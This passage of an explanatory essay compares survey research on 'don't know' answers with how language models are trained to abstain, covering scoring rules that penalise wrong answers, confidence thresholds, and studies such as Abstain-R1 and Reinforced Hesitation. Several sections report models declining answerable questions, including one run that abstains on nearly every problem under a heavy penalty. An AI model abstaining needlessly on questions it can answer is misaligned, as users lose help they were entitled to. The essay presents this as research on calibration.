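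At least one experiment points clearly the other way. Dolnicar and Grün (2014), in *Including Don't Know Answer Options in Brand Image Surveys Improves Data Quality*, asked about 2,000 people what they associated with various brands, using several common answer formats. They found that people used "don't know" mainly when they could not answer, rather than to avoid effort. Asking about brands may make this result more likely, because people who have never come across a company can't work out an answer, whereas almost anyone could form a view on the minimum wage with some thought. The two findings are compatible if people use "don't know" to save effort mostly on questions they could have answered by thinking harder.

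Web surveys raise a further doubt about the 2002 advice to leave out the "don't know" option. People online are less accountable because there is no interviewer, so the theory itself implies that they will take more shortcuts. Leaving out the option still allows other shortcuts, such as answering at random, which is easier with a click than aloud to a person. In Elkjær and Wlezien's online experiment, people almost never skipped a question when the option was missing, whereas nearly 5% of the voters in the oil-spill survey abstained without being explicitly invited to. The people interviewed in 1990 could still decline to answer, so the surveys that supported leaving the option out put less pressure on people to answer than a web survey now does.

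### Pressing people for an answer

If people often say "don't know" to avoid effort, asking them again should turn many of those replies into considered answers. Kuha, Butt and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Effect of Probing "Don't Know" Responses on Measurement Quality and Nonresponse in Surveys*. In 2013, interviewers asked 4,470 people in Bulgaria, Hungary and Portugal eight questions about welfare, without offering "don't know" as an option. For a random quarter of the sample, interviewers accepted any "don't know". When anyone else said "don't know", they replied that they were interested in the person's views, asked for "the answer that comes closest to what you think", and repeated the question once.

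About half of those who had said "don't know" then gave an answer, adding roughly 690 answers. The researchers judged the quality of these answers by how well each one fitted the same person's answers to related questions. Comparing them with everyone else's answers would not have been enough, because people who need pressing may hold different views. Their statistical model estimated how strongly each answer reflected an underlying attitude, allowing for differences in age, sex and education. A strength of zero would mean the answer carried no information about the attitude.

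The strength was 1.79 for immediate answers and 0.19 for answers after pressing when people were asked whether most unemployed people really try to find a job. The fall was smaller when people had to estimate a fact about their country. When they estimated how many people in every 100 lacked money for basic necessities, the strength fell from 1.98 to 1.17, so the answers after pressing were still fairly informative.

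Many of those who answered the attitude questions only after pressing chose "neither agree nor disagree". On the statement that benefits were insufficient for people in real need, someone at the centre of the model's attitude scale had a 5% probability of choosing this middle option when they answered at once and 53% after pressing. Pressing also made people's estimates on later questions less informative, even when they answered those questions straight away.

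These results are a bigger problem for the usual remedy, pressing respondents for an answer, than for the theory. A respondent who wants to save effort will, when pressed, look for the next easiest answer, which is the middle option. But a respondent with no opinion would choose it too, since it is the closest remaining option to "don't know". Either way, pressing uncovered few usable attitudes. Kuha and colleagues conclude that the evidence is against the practice, at least for questions and respondents like theirs.

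Online studies are more favourable to pressing people for an answer, although they mostly measure how many answers it yields. De Leeuw, Hox and Boevé (2016), in *Handling Do-Not-Know Answers*, compared several designs in a Dutch web panel. The design with the least missing data left out "don't know", let people skip questions, and followed each skip with a polite request to answer.

Ghassim (2025), in *The Effects of Interactive Requests on the Quantity and Quality of Survey Responses*, tested a similar request on 32,319 people in ten countries. People in the treatment group who tried to skip a question saw a message asking whether they wanted to continue without answering, which they could confirm. A random half of all respondents also had a "don't know" option, and choosing it did not trigger the message. Among those without the option, the request cut non-answers by 10% to 47%, depending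 on the question, with the largest reduction on whether to put the environment or the economy first. Few people had skipped to begin with, so even the statistically clear reductions amounted to less than one percentage point of all responses.

One of the six questions, which asked where the International Monetary Fund has its headquarters, had a right answer. The share of correct answers did not change, and Ghassim concludes that the request added answers without lowering their quality. The request added too few answers to support much confidence in that conclusion. It added at most about eight per thousand respondents, so even if all of them had been wrong, the share of correct answers would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

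Ghassim suggests several reasons why a request might work. It may remind people of a question they had overlooked, or persuade them that the researcher cares about the answer. It may also make skipping slower than answering, which Ghassim calls sanctioning. Satisficing theory predicts this last effect, because a person minimising effort will answer once declining takes more effort. But sanctioning gives them no reason to answer well, and the easiest reply may still be a random click.

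### What this view recommends for training a model

A developer who took this view would suspect that a model had learned to say "I don't know" because raters seldom mark it down. The remedy would be to penalize abstention, for example by deducting a fixed amount from the reward each time.

The size of the deduction matters because too large a deduction rewards guesses that are probably wrong. Suppose the reward is 2 for naming Barack Obama's children correctly, 0 for the wrong names and 0.5 for "I don't know". A model with a 40% chance of being right averages 0.8 by answering, so it already does better to answer. A model with a 10% chance averages only 0.2, so it does better to abstain. If the developer deducts 0.4 from every abstention, "I don't know" is worth only 0.1, and the second model will give names that are wrong nine times in ten. Survey researchers can tolerate some bad answers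 because they study averages over many people, but a user who asks a factual question receives only one answer.

The developer would also press for an attempt before accepting an abstention. It could require the model to write down what it recalls and its best guess before the model decides whether to give the user that guess. This resembles the systems that Zhang and colleagues describe, which withhold an answer only after the model has written it. It has the benefit of a follow-up question without forcing a poor answer on anyone. The results from Bulgaria, Hungary and Portugal give some reason to think pressing works better on factual questions than on matters of opinion, since the estimates people gave when pressed kept much more of their value than the attitudes they expressed when pressed.

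Those results also suggest how the policy could fail. Respondents who could no longer say "don't know" moved to "neither agree nor disagree", and a model that loses reward for abstaining might likewise move to vague replies, such as saying that Obama's children have often been in the news. The developer would have to penalize vague replies as abstentions, much as the grading scheme in *Cortex* puts both in one category.

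The survey evidence on fatigue has no obvious counterpart in a model, which does not tire of a questionnaire. The closest equivalent to effort is the amount of reasoning a model writes before it replies, which a developer can vary directly. Suppose a model abstains on 100 questions after a short attempt. If it gets 60 of them right when allowed to reason at length, more reasoning would have avoided most of those abstentions. If it gets only five right, penalizing abstention would mostly produce wrong answers.

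## The view that "don't know" hides answers people could give

A person can think carefully about a question, arrive at an answer and still say "don't know". Researchers who stress this possibility accept that respondents may be sincere and have made an effort, but think that a "don't know" often hides an answer the person could have given.

A "don't know" can hide different things, depending on the person's reason for saying it. Someone who fears disapproval has an answer but withholds it. An ambivalent person has reasons on both sides but hasn't reached an overall opinion. Someone who is unsure what the question means, perhaps because they can't tell what "government help" covers, could answer a clearer version. Someone with low self-confidence may have an answer that is probably right but not trust it enough to give it. A private questionnaire might get an answer from the person who fears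 disapproval, but it wouldn't make the question clearer to someone who doesn't understand it.

Other schools of thought recognise these causes too. Bolcic-Jankovic, Campbell and colleagues (2021) report in *Using "Don't Know" Responses in a Survey of Oncologists Regarding Medicinal Cannabis* that Schuman and Presser described "don't know" answers as "momentary hesitancies, evasions, or signs of ambivalence", and that Krosnick listed intimidation and self-protection as well as the wish to save effort. The schools disagree about how much usable information a "don't know" hides.

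### Opinions people would rather not voice

The best-known evidence on fear of disapproval comes from Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*. In 1992 the National Election Studies, a large American survey, asked whether the federal government should make sure that white and black children went to the same schools. Interviewers first asked people whether they had been concerned enough about the question to favour a side. In all, 35.3% gave no opinion, and 49.4% of those who took a side supported government action. Berinsky suspected that some opponents had used the first question to avoid stating their view. Even a person who objected only to federal interference might have feared that the interviewer would think them racist.

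Nobody can look up what the abstainers thought, so Berinsky estimated it with a selection model, which links two equations:

willingness to answer = effects of measured characteristics + u

support for integration = effects of measured characteristics + e

A person answers if the first total is above zero, and supports integration if the second is above zero. The terms u and e stand for everything the survey did not measure, and the model estimates the correlation between them, ρ. If ρ is zero, people who answered are a fair guide to abstainers with the same measured characteristics. If ρ is positive, people who are more willing to answer for unmeasured reasons also tend to be more favourable to integration, so abstainers are more opposed to it than people with the same measured characteristics who answered.

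The model can estimate the correlation ρ without data on abstainers' opinions by comparing people who answered although they were unlikely to with people who were likely to answer. Berinsky's estimate was 0.753, with a standard error of 0.224. At that value, someone who answered despite having a 30% chance of doing so should be about 0.87 standard deviations more supportive than their measured characteristics suggest. For someone with a 90% chance of answering, the difference is about 0.15.

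After the correction, estimated support fell from 49.4% to 35.9%. That figure for the whole sample implies that only about 11% of the abstainers were supporters. This is a strong conclusion about people who gave no opinion, and it depends on several assumptions.

One assumption of the model is that every abstainer leans one way or the other. The model gives a probable position even to someone who has never thought about school integration, so it cannot separate a hidden opinion from a missing one. It also requires a variable that affects whether people answer but has no direct effect on their opinion. Berinsky used political knowledge, how often people discussed politics, and how hard they had been to contact. The contact measures made no clear difference to whether people answered, so the estimate of ρ depends mostly on knowledge and discussion. If knowing more about politics directly changes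 people's views on integration, that estimate will be wrong.

Even a correct ρ would not show that people said "don't know" out of fear. People who care about integration are probably both more willing to answer and more likely to support it, while an opponent who rarely thinks about the subject could truthfully say they were not concerned enough to take a side. Berinsky also found that people interviewed by a black interviewer were more likely to express support for integration, but not clearly less likely to answer. They seem to have adjusted the opinions they expressed rather than withheld them, although the estimate for withholding is imprecise.

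Berinsky checked the method against a real vote, the 1989 race for mayor of New York. Polls taken days before the election put David Dinkins, who was black, 14 to 18 points ahead of Rudolph Giuliani, who was white, but Dinkins won by less than two points. In the poll he analysed, Dinkins had 56.4% of those who chose one of the two men, compared with 51.2% in the election. The selection model predicted 51.8%, while the same model without the correction predicted 55.3%.

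The match is impressive, but it covers only one election, and Berinsky already knew the result. The 14% of voters who were undecided in that poll would have had to split about four to one for Giuliani to account for the whole error. Some of the error could instead have come from people who told the pollster they supported Dinkins and then voted for Giuliani or did not vote.

Fear of the interviewer is unlikely to be a general cause of "don't know" answers. In the oil-spill survey described earlier, people abstained more often when they voted in secret, whereas fear would have made them abstain less often. But an oil-spill plan carries no stigma, and Berinsky's argument is about questions where one side might seem shameful.

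Berinsky's later work on social welfare policy gives a different reason for "don't know" answers. He argued that poorer people and those who favour equality say "don't know" more often because they find it harder to turn their interests and values into a position on a particular policy, and that polls therefore make the public look less favourable to the welfare state than they would if everyone answered. A 2005 review of his 2004 book, *Silent Voices*, quotes his term for the general problem, "exclusion bias", which means leaving out the preferences of people who say they don't know where they stand. *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality* (Althaus, 1996) reached a similar conclusion. Well-informed people tend to be affluent and choose "no opinion" less often, so they can tilt a poll towards economic conservatism even when they are few.

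An opponent of integration who kept quiet had an answer that a researcher could recover. But a poor respondent who gives no position on a welfare bill may never have formed one, even if someone could predict one from the respondent's interests.

### Do people know more facts than they admit?

On a factual question, a researcher can ask people to guess and then score their answers. Pew Research Center (2010) gives the example of asking whether unemployment is closer to 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, "or don't you know". Someone who is fairly sure it is 10% may choose the last option, which would lead the survey to understate what the public knows. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option*, a study of tests on autism, describes how partial knowledge can also be missed. A person who can rule out one or two options, but can't choose among the rest, may say "don't know" and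 look no different from someone who knows nothing.

The political scientist Jeffery Mondak criticised measures of political knowledge on these grounds. *Developing Valid Knowledge Scales* (Mondak 2001) compared ways of handling "don't know" answers, using a pilot for the National Election Studies and a survey in Tallahassee, Florida. Researchers usually offered "don't know" as an option and scored it as a wrong answer, which favours people who guess. Suppose Anna and Ben each know four answers out of ten, and every question has four options. Ben guesses at the other six and gets 1.5 right on average, for a score of 5.5. Anna says "don't know" to the other six and scores 4. Mondak recommended listing the possible answers and leaving out "don't know", as educational tests do, so that people like Anna would guess too.

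If some groups guess more readily than others, the usual practice also creates false differences between them. Mondak and Mary Anderson estimated in 2004 that about half the gap between men's and women's scores on political knowledge came from such response habits. Lizotte and Sidman (2009), in *Explaining the Gender Gap in Political Knowledge*, attribute the difference to risk aversion, which makes women less likely to guess when they are unsure. They found that scales that ignore this significantly understate women's knowledge. Mondak also expected personality to matter because self-confident people and risk-takers guess more, according to Smith, Clifford and Jerit's (2020) summary of the argument. The evidence for this is weaker. A 2017 study by Stephen Jessee, which Elkjær and Wlezien cite, found that differences on the five standard personality traits did not matter.

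Mondak's argument combines two claims. The first is that Anna's lower score is unfair even if she knows nothing about the other six questions, because Ben gained 1.5 points by luck. The second, stronger claim is that her "don't know" answers hide knowledge. Researchers can test this by making people like Anna guess.

### Scoring the guesses against chance

In *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008) let people answer "don't know" and then asked those who did for their best guess. The guesses were statistically no better than chance, and the researchers concluded that there was little partial knowledge behind the "don't know" answers.

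Suppose 100 people who said "don't know" about unemployment each have to choose one of the four figures. If none of them knows anything, about 25 will still be right. If 40 are right, some of them must have known something. The standard correction assumes that each person either knows the answer or picks at random. With K people who know, the number right should be K + (100 − K)/4. Setting this equal to 40 gives K = 20. A quicker route to the same figure is to subtract a third of the wrong answers from the right ones:

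40 − 60/3 = 20

The divisor is 3 because random guessing among four options produces three wrong answers for every right one.

Partial knowledge also raises the count. If all 100 people could rule out two of the figures and guessed between the other two, about 50 would be right, and the corrected count of people who knew the answer would be 33. That count would be wrong, but the score would still show that the group knew something. A score at chance level is therefore evidence against partial knowledge as well as full knowledge.

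The strength of that evidence depends on the number of guesses. With 100 guesses, luck alone often produces 30 right answers, and a researcher would need about 34 to rule out luck by the usual standard. If 10 of the 100 people really knew the answer, the group would get 32.5 right on average, and the test would miss the hidden knowledge more often than not. A result no better than chance can therefore be consistent with a small amount of hidden knowledge, but not with the large amount needed to justify Mondak's recommendation.

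The same correction can also score Anna and Ben fairly without forcing Anna to guess. Ben is expected to get 5.5 right and 4.5 wrong, so his corrected score is 5.5 − 4.5/3 = 4. Anna has no wrong answers to subtract, so she keeps her 4. Mondak was right that the usual scoring is unfair, but researchers can correct for this and still offer "don't know", as long as the "don't know" answers hide little knowledge.

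Robert Luskin and John Bullock (2011) tested whether "don't know" answers (DKs) hide knowledge in two surveys of national samples, randomly varying whether the questions discouraged DKs. On multiple-choice questions, discouraging DKs produced many more right answers, but most of the increase came from lucky guesses. On open questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, the increase was genuine but small. One of the two later wrote, in a comment on an article in The Argument, that women's DKs did conceal some knowledge, while men's concealed none that the researchers could find, but considered this less important than the main result that for both sexes a DK usually meant a real lack of knowledge. These findings support part of Mondak's case about women, but not the view that the public knows far more than it admits.

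Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated the experiment online. On two survey platforms, they found no sign of hidden knowledge, which matches Luskin and Bullock's result. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay, respondents did hide knowledge behind "don't know". Brown and Pope attribute this to the workers' experience of attention checks and other quality controls, which had taught them to avoid mistakes. If that is correct, how much knowledge a "don't know" hides depends partly on the consequences respondents have faced for past errors.

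Forcing people to answer can also exaggerate their knowledge. Online respondents may look the answer up, and Smith, Clifford and Jerit report that as many as 41% of participants did so in some studies. Others choose the answer that suits their party. A government supporter who assumes that unemployment has fallen will be right whenever it has, and will beat chance without knowing the figures. In *A Measurement Gap?*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) found that knowledge gaps between supporters of the two American parties shrank by roughly 40% when they removed question features that encourage guessing. The resulting scales were also more reliable. This is a problem for Mondak's remedy, because guesses that follow party loyalty are not random and the chance correction does not remove them.

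### Who says "don't know" more often

DKs vary with income as well as sex. In *The Willingness to State an Opinion*, Laurison (2015) found that Americans with lower incomes were more likely to answer "don't know" to political questions, and argued that income affects whether people feel entitled to have political opinions at all. A London School of Economics (LSE) blog article (2023) describes sixty years of answers to a question about the most important problem facing the country. About 11% were "don't know" or "no opinion", while 3.5% named health care. Ignorance is a poor explanation, since the question has no wrong answer and needs no special knowledge. Some people may have felt that their view did not count, though others may have had no interest in politics.

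Health surveys provide the most detailed figures. In *"Don't Know" Responses to Risk Perception Measures*, Waters, Hay and colleagues (2013) looked at how people answered questions about their own risk of colorectal cancer.

| Survey | People | How the question asked about risk | "Don't know" offered? | Said "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Health Interview Survey | 31,202 | Compared with other people | No | 6.9% |
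| Health Information National Trends Survey | 1,937 | Compared with other people | No | 7.5% |
| Health Information National Trends Survey | 1,937 | Own risk | No | 8.7% |
| Clinic patients from low-income communities | 769 | Own "chance" | Yes | 49.1% |
| Clinic patients from low-income communities | 769 | Own "likelihood" | Yes | 69.3% |

The clinic's patients differed from the people in the national surveys, and the clinic, unlike the surveys, offered a "don't know" option, so the figures don't show how much each difference contributed. But the DK rate also varied by 20 points between two wordings given to the same patients, which suggests that doubt about the question was one cause. Across the surveys, DKs were generally more common among people with little education and others who tend to have worse health.

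Waters, Hay and colleagues (2020) later summarized their research in *We Don't Know What They "Don't Know"*. They report no evidence that these respondents were saving effort, and they regard most of the DKs as real uncertainty, which supports the honest-report view. They also found that people who answered DK tended to avoid threatening health information, so some may have suspected that their risk was high and preferred not to think about it.

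Whichever explanation is right, dropping people who say "don't know" about their risk biases the result, because they are less likely than those who answer to keep up with cancer screening. Suppose 700 people in a sample of 1,000 answer the risk question and 60% of them are up to date, while only 40% of the other 300 are. The true rate is 54%, but a researcher who analyses only those who answered will report 60% and miss the people most in need of help. Removing the "don't know" option doesn't solve the problem either. Waters and colleagues report that surveys without it produce misleadingly low estimates of how much risk people think they face.

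Even specialists give DKs that match what they say about their knowledge. Bolcic-Jankovic and colleagues surveyed 237 American cancer doctors about medicinal cannabis. Those who felt they knew too little to recommend it gave a median of seven DKs, compared with two among those who felt they knew enough. Most of the DKs about its benefits for children came from doctors who treated only adults. These are good signs that the DKs were sincere, but they can't rule out low self-confidence. A doctor who underrates her knowledge would say both that she knew too little to recommend cannabis and that she didn't know the answers.

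### Keeping the guess beside the abstention

A developer who suspected that a model's "I don't know" replies hid partial knowledge could still allow them, but have the model privately record its best guess and its estimated chance of being right. A developer worried about avoided effort would also require the guess. The model might reply "I don't know" both when asked to name Barack Obama's children and when asked when the invented Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation opened. The record could show "Malia and Sasha, 60%" for the first question and a year with a 1% chance for the second, but training based only on the reply would not distinguish the two cases.

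A "don't know" answer in a survey also gives no direct information about the person's confidence, as Graham points out. YouGov has tested a "certainty-in-knowledge" format for political questions, in which people indicate how sure they are of an answer. Recording a model's degree of confidence would also let the developer set different standards for different uses, such as a quiz and advice on medicines.

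The developer would have to check the probabilities the model recorded, since a model can be wrong about how likely its guesses are to be right. If it gave 500 withheld guesses a 60% chance each, about 300 should be right. On multiple-choice questions, the developer should also compare the share of right guesses with what random guessing would produce, as Sturgis and colleagues did. A model that gets 25% of its withheld guesses right among four options has shown no hidden knowledge. On an open question, such as the names of someone's children, random guesses would almost never be right, so even 10% would suggest some knowledge.

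Brown and Pope's result suggests that how the developer scores the guess also matters. Their respondents hid knowledge where they had learned that mistakes would hurt them, and a model that loses reward for every wrong guess might learn to leave the hidden guess blank. The developer could avoid this by giving the hidden guess a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong or missing. The model would then never lose reward by guessing, even with a 1% chance of being right, and would do best by recording the answer it considers most likely. The developer would still reward the reply the user sees separately, so the model would have no new reason to present a weak guess as an answer.

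## The view that scoring rules, not raters, should decide when a model abstains

If a model has a 60% chance of naming Barack Obama's children correctly, whether it should answer or abstain depends on how much worse wrong names are than no names. In RLHF, nobody specifies this difference, so the raters' preferences set it implicitly. Some AI researchers would instead fix the scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in advance.

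Raters are least useful here when they don't know the answer themselves. Suppose they don't know whether "Malia and Sasha" or "Jenna and Barbara" is correct, so the reward model scores both answers 1.5 and "I don't know" 0.5. Answering then scores 1.5 whether the model is 1% or 99% sure, so training doesn't teach it to abstain when it is unsure. If "I don't know" scored 2 instead, abstaining would always be the better choice, even when the model was sure of the names. A reward can teach a model when to abstain only if right answers score higher than wrong ones, which an answer key can ensure.

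### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

Tests with an answer key can still discourage abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, and an abstention earns 0, so guessing never scores worse. Of the ten popular tests the paper examined, nine used this kind of grading. In the tenth, a language model marks replies from 1 to 10, and the marking guide suggests that "I don't know" may score below a fair reply containing invented facts.

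Test scores matter because developers use them to choose data, algorithms and finished models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. For example, if one model answers all the questions on a 100-question test and gets 25 right, while another answers only 50 and gets 24 right, the first has the higher accuracy despite making 49 more errors.

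The same researchers tested a simple way to reduce errors on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Over 4,326 questions, this reduced wrong answers for every model, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who reports only accuracy would conclude that the method made the model worse.

Kalai and colleagues also explain errors that arise before any rater is involved. In its first stage of training, a model learns to continue text, but it can't work out facts that follow no pattern, such as a person's birthday. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the share of such facts a model gets wrong after this stage should be at least roughly the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. OpenAI's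 *Why language models hallucinate* stresses that these errors are avoidable, because later training could teach the model to abstain. Right-or-wrong grading removes the incentive to abstain.

### Reasoning training without raters

If this account is right, abstention should decline under right-or-wrong rewards even when no rater takes part. The best-known evidence comes from AbstentionBench, a large test published in 2025 by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, which consists mostly of questions a model should decline to answer. They found that training models to reason at length reduced abstention by 24% on average. But some of the reasoning models they tested had learned by imitating another model's written solutions, without direct rewards during that training. DeepSeek-R1, which supplied some of those solutions, had been trained partly with a reward model of human preferences. Reasoning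 training can therefore reduce abstention, but this result does not establish that the grading is the cause.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Abstain-R1*. They trained a small model on problems with checkable answers, mixed with problems that nobody could solve because something was missing, such as the definition of a variable y. The model declined 9.4% of unsolvable problems before training and 68.1% after the full training. When they left the unsolvable problems out of training, the model declined only 4.4% of unsolvable problems and 0.5% of solvable ones. A program graded the solvable problems against a key, so raters' tastes could not have caused the fall from 9.4% to 4.4%. However, the reward also deducted a point for "I don't know" on a solvable problem, which discourages abstention more strongly than ordinary right-or-wrong grading does.

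### From a penalty to a confidence threshold

The proposed remedy is to make a wrong answer cost more than an abstention. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, where λ is a penalty the developer chooses. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect the following score if it answers:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero:

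p > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, the probability of being right above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. It is 1/2 for λ = 1, 3/4 for λ = 3 and 9/10 for λ = 9. A model that is 60% sure of the children's names should give them when λ = 1, for an expected score of 0.2. When λ = 3 it should abstain, because answering would have an expected score of −0.6. When λ = 0, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

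A developer can also choose the threshold t first and calculate the penalty as λ = t/(1 − t). (Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula yields 3, the figure in the 2026 paper.) Scoring wrong answers 0 and abstentions t sets the same threshold. Adding λ to all three scores and dividing them by 1 + λ converts the first scheme into the second, so a model that maximises its expected score should behave identically under both.

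Schools used such rules long before language models existed. Kalai and colleagues list three Indian entrance examinations and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE among the tests that have penalised wrong answers or given partial credit for a blank. The correction for guessing that survey researchers apply to four-option questions subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer, so λ = 1/3. Its threshold is 1/4, the chance that a blind guess is right, so blind guessing gains nothing on average, but anyone who can rule out an option still benefits from guessing. The penalties proposed for language models are much larger and are meant to deter even guesses that are better than blind.

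Deducting a fixed amount for abstaining, the remedy that satisficing theory suggests, also fits this framework. In the earlier example, where the right names earned 2 and "I don't know" earned 0.5, the deduction of 0.4 lowers the threshold for answering from 25% to 5%. At least for questions with a known answer, those who want to welcome "I don't know" and those who want to discourage it are then disagreeing about how much it should score.

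### Training under a penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, applied this rule in reinforcement learning, a method they called Reinforced Hesitation. They first used logic puzzles in which the solver must work out which inhabitants of an island always lie and which always tell the truth. They trained a separate copy of a small model for each penalty from 0 to 20. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

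They then trained a somewhat larger model on the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but it also cut right answers from 88.6% to about 63% and raised abstention from almost nothing to 34%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty used to judge it. The table shows the scores of three of the trained models, in points per 100 problems, under three penalties.

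| Penalty used for scoring | Trained with λ = 0 | Trained with λ = 1 | Trained with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 87.6 | 62.9 |
| 1 | 77.2 | 81.4 | 60.1 |
| 10 | −25.4 | 25.1 | 35.4 |

Of these three, each model does best under the penalty it trained with. The model with λ = 1 gave up only one right answer per 100 problems and almost halved the errors. The model with λ = 10 gave up about 26 right answers to avoid nine wrong ones. If the unpenalised model is a fair guide to what the λ = 10 model could have answered, the λ = 10 model would have got about three-quarters of the problems it declined right. The usual measure would count all of those abstentions as needless. But the threshold for λ = 10 is 91%, so the rule requires the model to decline a problem it has a 75% chance of getting right.

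*Abstain-R1* addresses needless abstention with a different scoring rule. On unsolvable problems, the model earned 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it also identified what was missing. On solvable problems, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. Liang and colleagues repeated the training with weaker penalties for saying "I don't know" on solvable problems.

| Score for "I don't know" on a solvable problem | Solvable problems declined | Solvable problems answered correctly | Unsolvable problems declined |
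|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2% | 46.1% | 82.4% |
| −0.5 | 22.8% | 57.1% | 63.9% |
| −1 | 20.4% | 57.2% | 68.1% |

Removing the penalty raised needless abstention from 20.4% to 36.2% and lowered accuracy on solvable problems by 11 points. Much of this effect occurs because the model can't be sure whether a problem is solvable. Suppose it solves half the solvable problems and always identifies what is missing from the unsolvable ones. Without the penalty, abstaining scores better once the chance that a problem is unsolvable exceeds one in three. With the full penalty, the chance must exceed 60%.

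This rule teaches a model to recognise questions that have no answer, rather than questions it can't answer itself. On a problem known to be solvable, it scores "I don't know" lower than a wrong answer, the reverse of what Kalai and colleagues recommend. A model trained this way would score best by guessing the names of Obama's children, however unsure it was, because the question clearly has an answer. Developers therefore have to choose a score for abstaining that fits the kind of ignorance they care about.

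### When a model stops answering altogether

The threshold formula assumes that a model decides whether to abstain on each question separately. Training may instead make it abstain more or less often across all questions. On the logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues' model with λ = 20 ended up abstaining every time. With λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training before falling back to 10%.

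In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) try to predict when a model will recover from such a phase. In one experiment, they trained a small model on grade-school mathematics, where it initially got 70.1% of its answers right. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining score the same on average when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained the model with penalties above and below that value and tested it on 500 new problems.

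| Penalty λ | Confidence threshold | New problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.6 (two runs) | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| About 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| About 2.9 | 75% | About 6% |
| About 9.4 (two runs) | 90% | 99% or more in both |

At a penalty of 9.4, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. This can happen because the model writes eight replies to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If attempts lose points on average, "I don't know" scores above the average in a typical group that contains both attempts and abstentions, so the model abstains more. It then makes fewer attempts and has fewer chances to improve at mathematics.

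The model's answers also become more accurate during training, so the outcome depends on whether accuracy rises enough for answering to gain points before the model stops answering. At a penalty of 2.9, answering lost points at first, but within 40 steps the model's accuracy when it answered passed the required 75%. At a penalty of 9.4, it needed 90% accuracy and had reached only 77% in one run and 80% in the other when it stopped answering.

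The mathematics runs included no penalty between the two on either side of the collapse, which differ by a factor of three, so they do not show how abrupt the change is. A logic task gives a finer comparison. The model could claim without proof that a conclusion followed from given facts and receive a guaranteed reward, or it could try to show that the conclusion did not follow and receive a larger reward if a checker accepted the attempt. When an attempt was initially worth 80% of the guaranteed reward, the model stopped making attempts in every run. At 95% it kept making them in all four runs, and at 93% one run of two clearly recovered. Near the boundary, a modest change in the reward, or just the order of the training problems, can change the result.

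These findings give a developer a practical reason to start with a mild penalty and raise it only after the model's accuracy passes the new threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov found that a similar schedule worked on the logic task, though they did not test it on abstention. Their models were also small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters.

### Questions without an answer key

A penalty for wrong answers requires someone or something to identify them. Errors are easy to identify in a sum or a list of a president's children, but much harder in a biography with forty claims, two of them false. Kalai and colleagues would count any reply containing a falsehood as an error, but admit that degrees of error would be more natural. Mohamadi and colleagues leave for later work answers that a program cannot check exactly.

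Developers can use a language model as the grader, as Liang and colleagues did to judge whether a reply had identified the missing information. But the grader's mistakes change the threshold. With λ = 3, a grader that accepts one wrong answer in ten lowers the threshold only slightly, from 75% to about 72%, but one that accepts half of the wrong answers lowers it to 50%. A grader is most likely to accept convincing errors, so developers would have to test it on those in particular.

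Attitude questions limit the scoring rule in a more basic way, because no answer key can mark the reply and p has no meaning. The rule therefore cannot settle the survey dispute over them. A defender can reply that the rule doesn't need to cover everything, since developers could keep raters for tone, clarity and matters of opinion, and score factual answers against a key, with a penalty for wrong ones.

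### Choosing the penalty

Someone still has to choose λ, which no answer key contains. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to thresholds of 50% and 99%, but say that developers have to find a workable value by experiment. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Every positive penalty satisfies that ranking, so the ranking doesn't determine the threshold. Kalai and colleagues add that the harm an error does depends on the question, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

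The best answer to this objection is that raters choose a penalty too, without anyone seeing it. Whatever scores a reward model gives to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, they imply a threshold:

t = (score of "I don't know" − score of wrong answer) / (score of right answer − score of wrong answer)

If the right names score 2.5, the wrong names 0.5 and "I don't know" 1.5, the threshold is 1/2, as with λ = 1. If the wrong names instead score 1.5 and "I don't know" 0.5, as in the first example of a reward model, the threshold is −1, so the model scores higher by answering, however unlikely it is to be right. Few developers would openly choose that threshold. An explicit penalty at least lets other people see the choice and object to it.

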